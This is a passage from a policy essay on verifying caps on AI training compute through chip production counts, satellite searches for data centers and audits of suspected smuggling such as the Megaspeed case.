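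A fixed limit can also become too strict. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Many of them will probably be unremarkable by then. Regulators could be examining hundreds of ordinary models while a small, efficient and more dangerous one stayed below the threshold.

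A hidden project might improve less than sixfold a year. It would have to learn the new methods, which companies increasingly keep secret, or discover them itself. Discovery takes computing power because researchers have to test their ideas, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60–80% of overall AI progress to better algorithms, but it also counts computing power for experiments among the things that produce them. An agreement that limited the world's total stock of AI chips might therefore slow the improvement that undermines its threshold. The sixfold rate comes from years when the stock was growing very fast, and nobody knows what it would be under a cap.

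Chips also matter after training. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that AI agents can solve harder tasks when they can use more computing power while working. Someone who stole a finished model could get more out of it with 10,000 hidden chips than with 100, without training anything.

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits on pretraining loss, a measure closer to capability that shows how well a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan supports work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in this one. Pretraining loss leaves out what models learn through reinforcement learning, such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Inspectors would also need access to the models, which is much harder to get for a secret project than for a known company.

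### Counting and searching

A production count and a search for data centers work well together. The count gives the number of missing chips but not their locations, which a search can find. A search can't show on its own that there is nothing left to find.

Suppose the count shows that 50,000 H100s are missing. Satellites can reliably spot sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s. If analysts find no unknown site of that size, the missing chips must be in storage, spread over at least five smaller sites, or hidden inside facilities that inspectors already know about. If only 500 were missing, satellite images would be little help, and sales records would be a better way to look for them.

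Searches can also show that a count is wrong. If inspectors find a chip that appears on no list, or more chips than the records account for, either some factory's production went unreported or the opening stock was miscounted. For countries that report nothing, outside estimates of their data centers give at least a minimum chip count. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

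Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, was a small version of this process. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified substantially all the chips, but it has not disclosed how many were in those warehouses. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia reported visiting said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The dispute also matters for the estimates because these chips account for 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of allegations, although Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

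A country's data center capacity can also give reason to question a sale before anyone inspects a warehouse. In the Super Micro case, a Bangkok company reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald notes that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of data center capacity in total.

Scher and colleagues would follow every chip from the factory, while Baker and colleagues rely mostly on checks of chips already in use. The choice between these methods depends largely on how strict the limit is. A 90-day run of 10^27 operations needs about 320,000 H100s drawing 320 megawatts, and satellites should find a site that large without factory monitoring. A run of 10^26 operations needs 32 megawatts over the same period, but a cheat could stretch it over a year and draw only about 8 megawatts. Satellites have no realistic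 chance of finding a run of 10^24 operations.

Better algorithms quickly make satellite searches less useful. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the work of a 32-megawatt cluster needs only about 5 megawatts after one year, which is less than satellites can reliably spot. A count has no such cutoff, but it takes much more work as the number of hidden chips shrinks. In the hypothetical industry described earlier, inspectors had to re-test 225 rejected dies to look for 32,000 hidden ones. To look for 150, they would have to re-test about 47,000. To be 95% confident that fewer than 150 chips were missing from a stock of 10 million, they would have to choose about 200,000 at random and find every one.

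The choice between satellite searches and a production count depends as much on access as on arithmetic. Satellite searches don't need a country's permission, so they have to be the main method in a country that keeps inspectors out of its factories, and also early in an agreement, when most chips were made before the count began. After that, a count is the better main tool for any limit that a cluster under 10 megawatts could break. Neither method would catch a forbidden run on rented chips in a declared data center, because inspectors would already know about both the chips and the building. They would have to find the run in the operator's records or through checks on the chips themselves.
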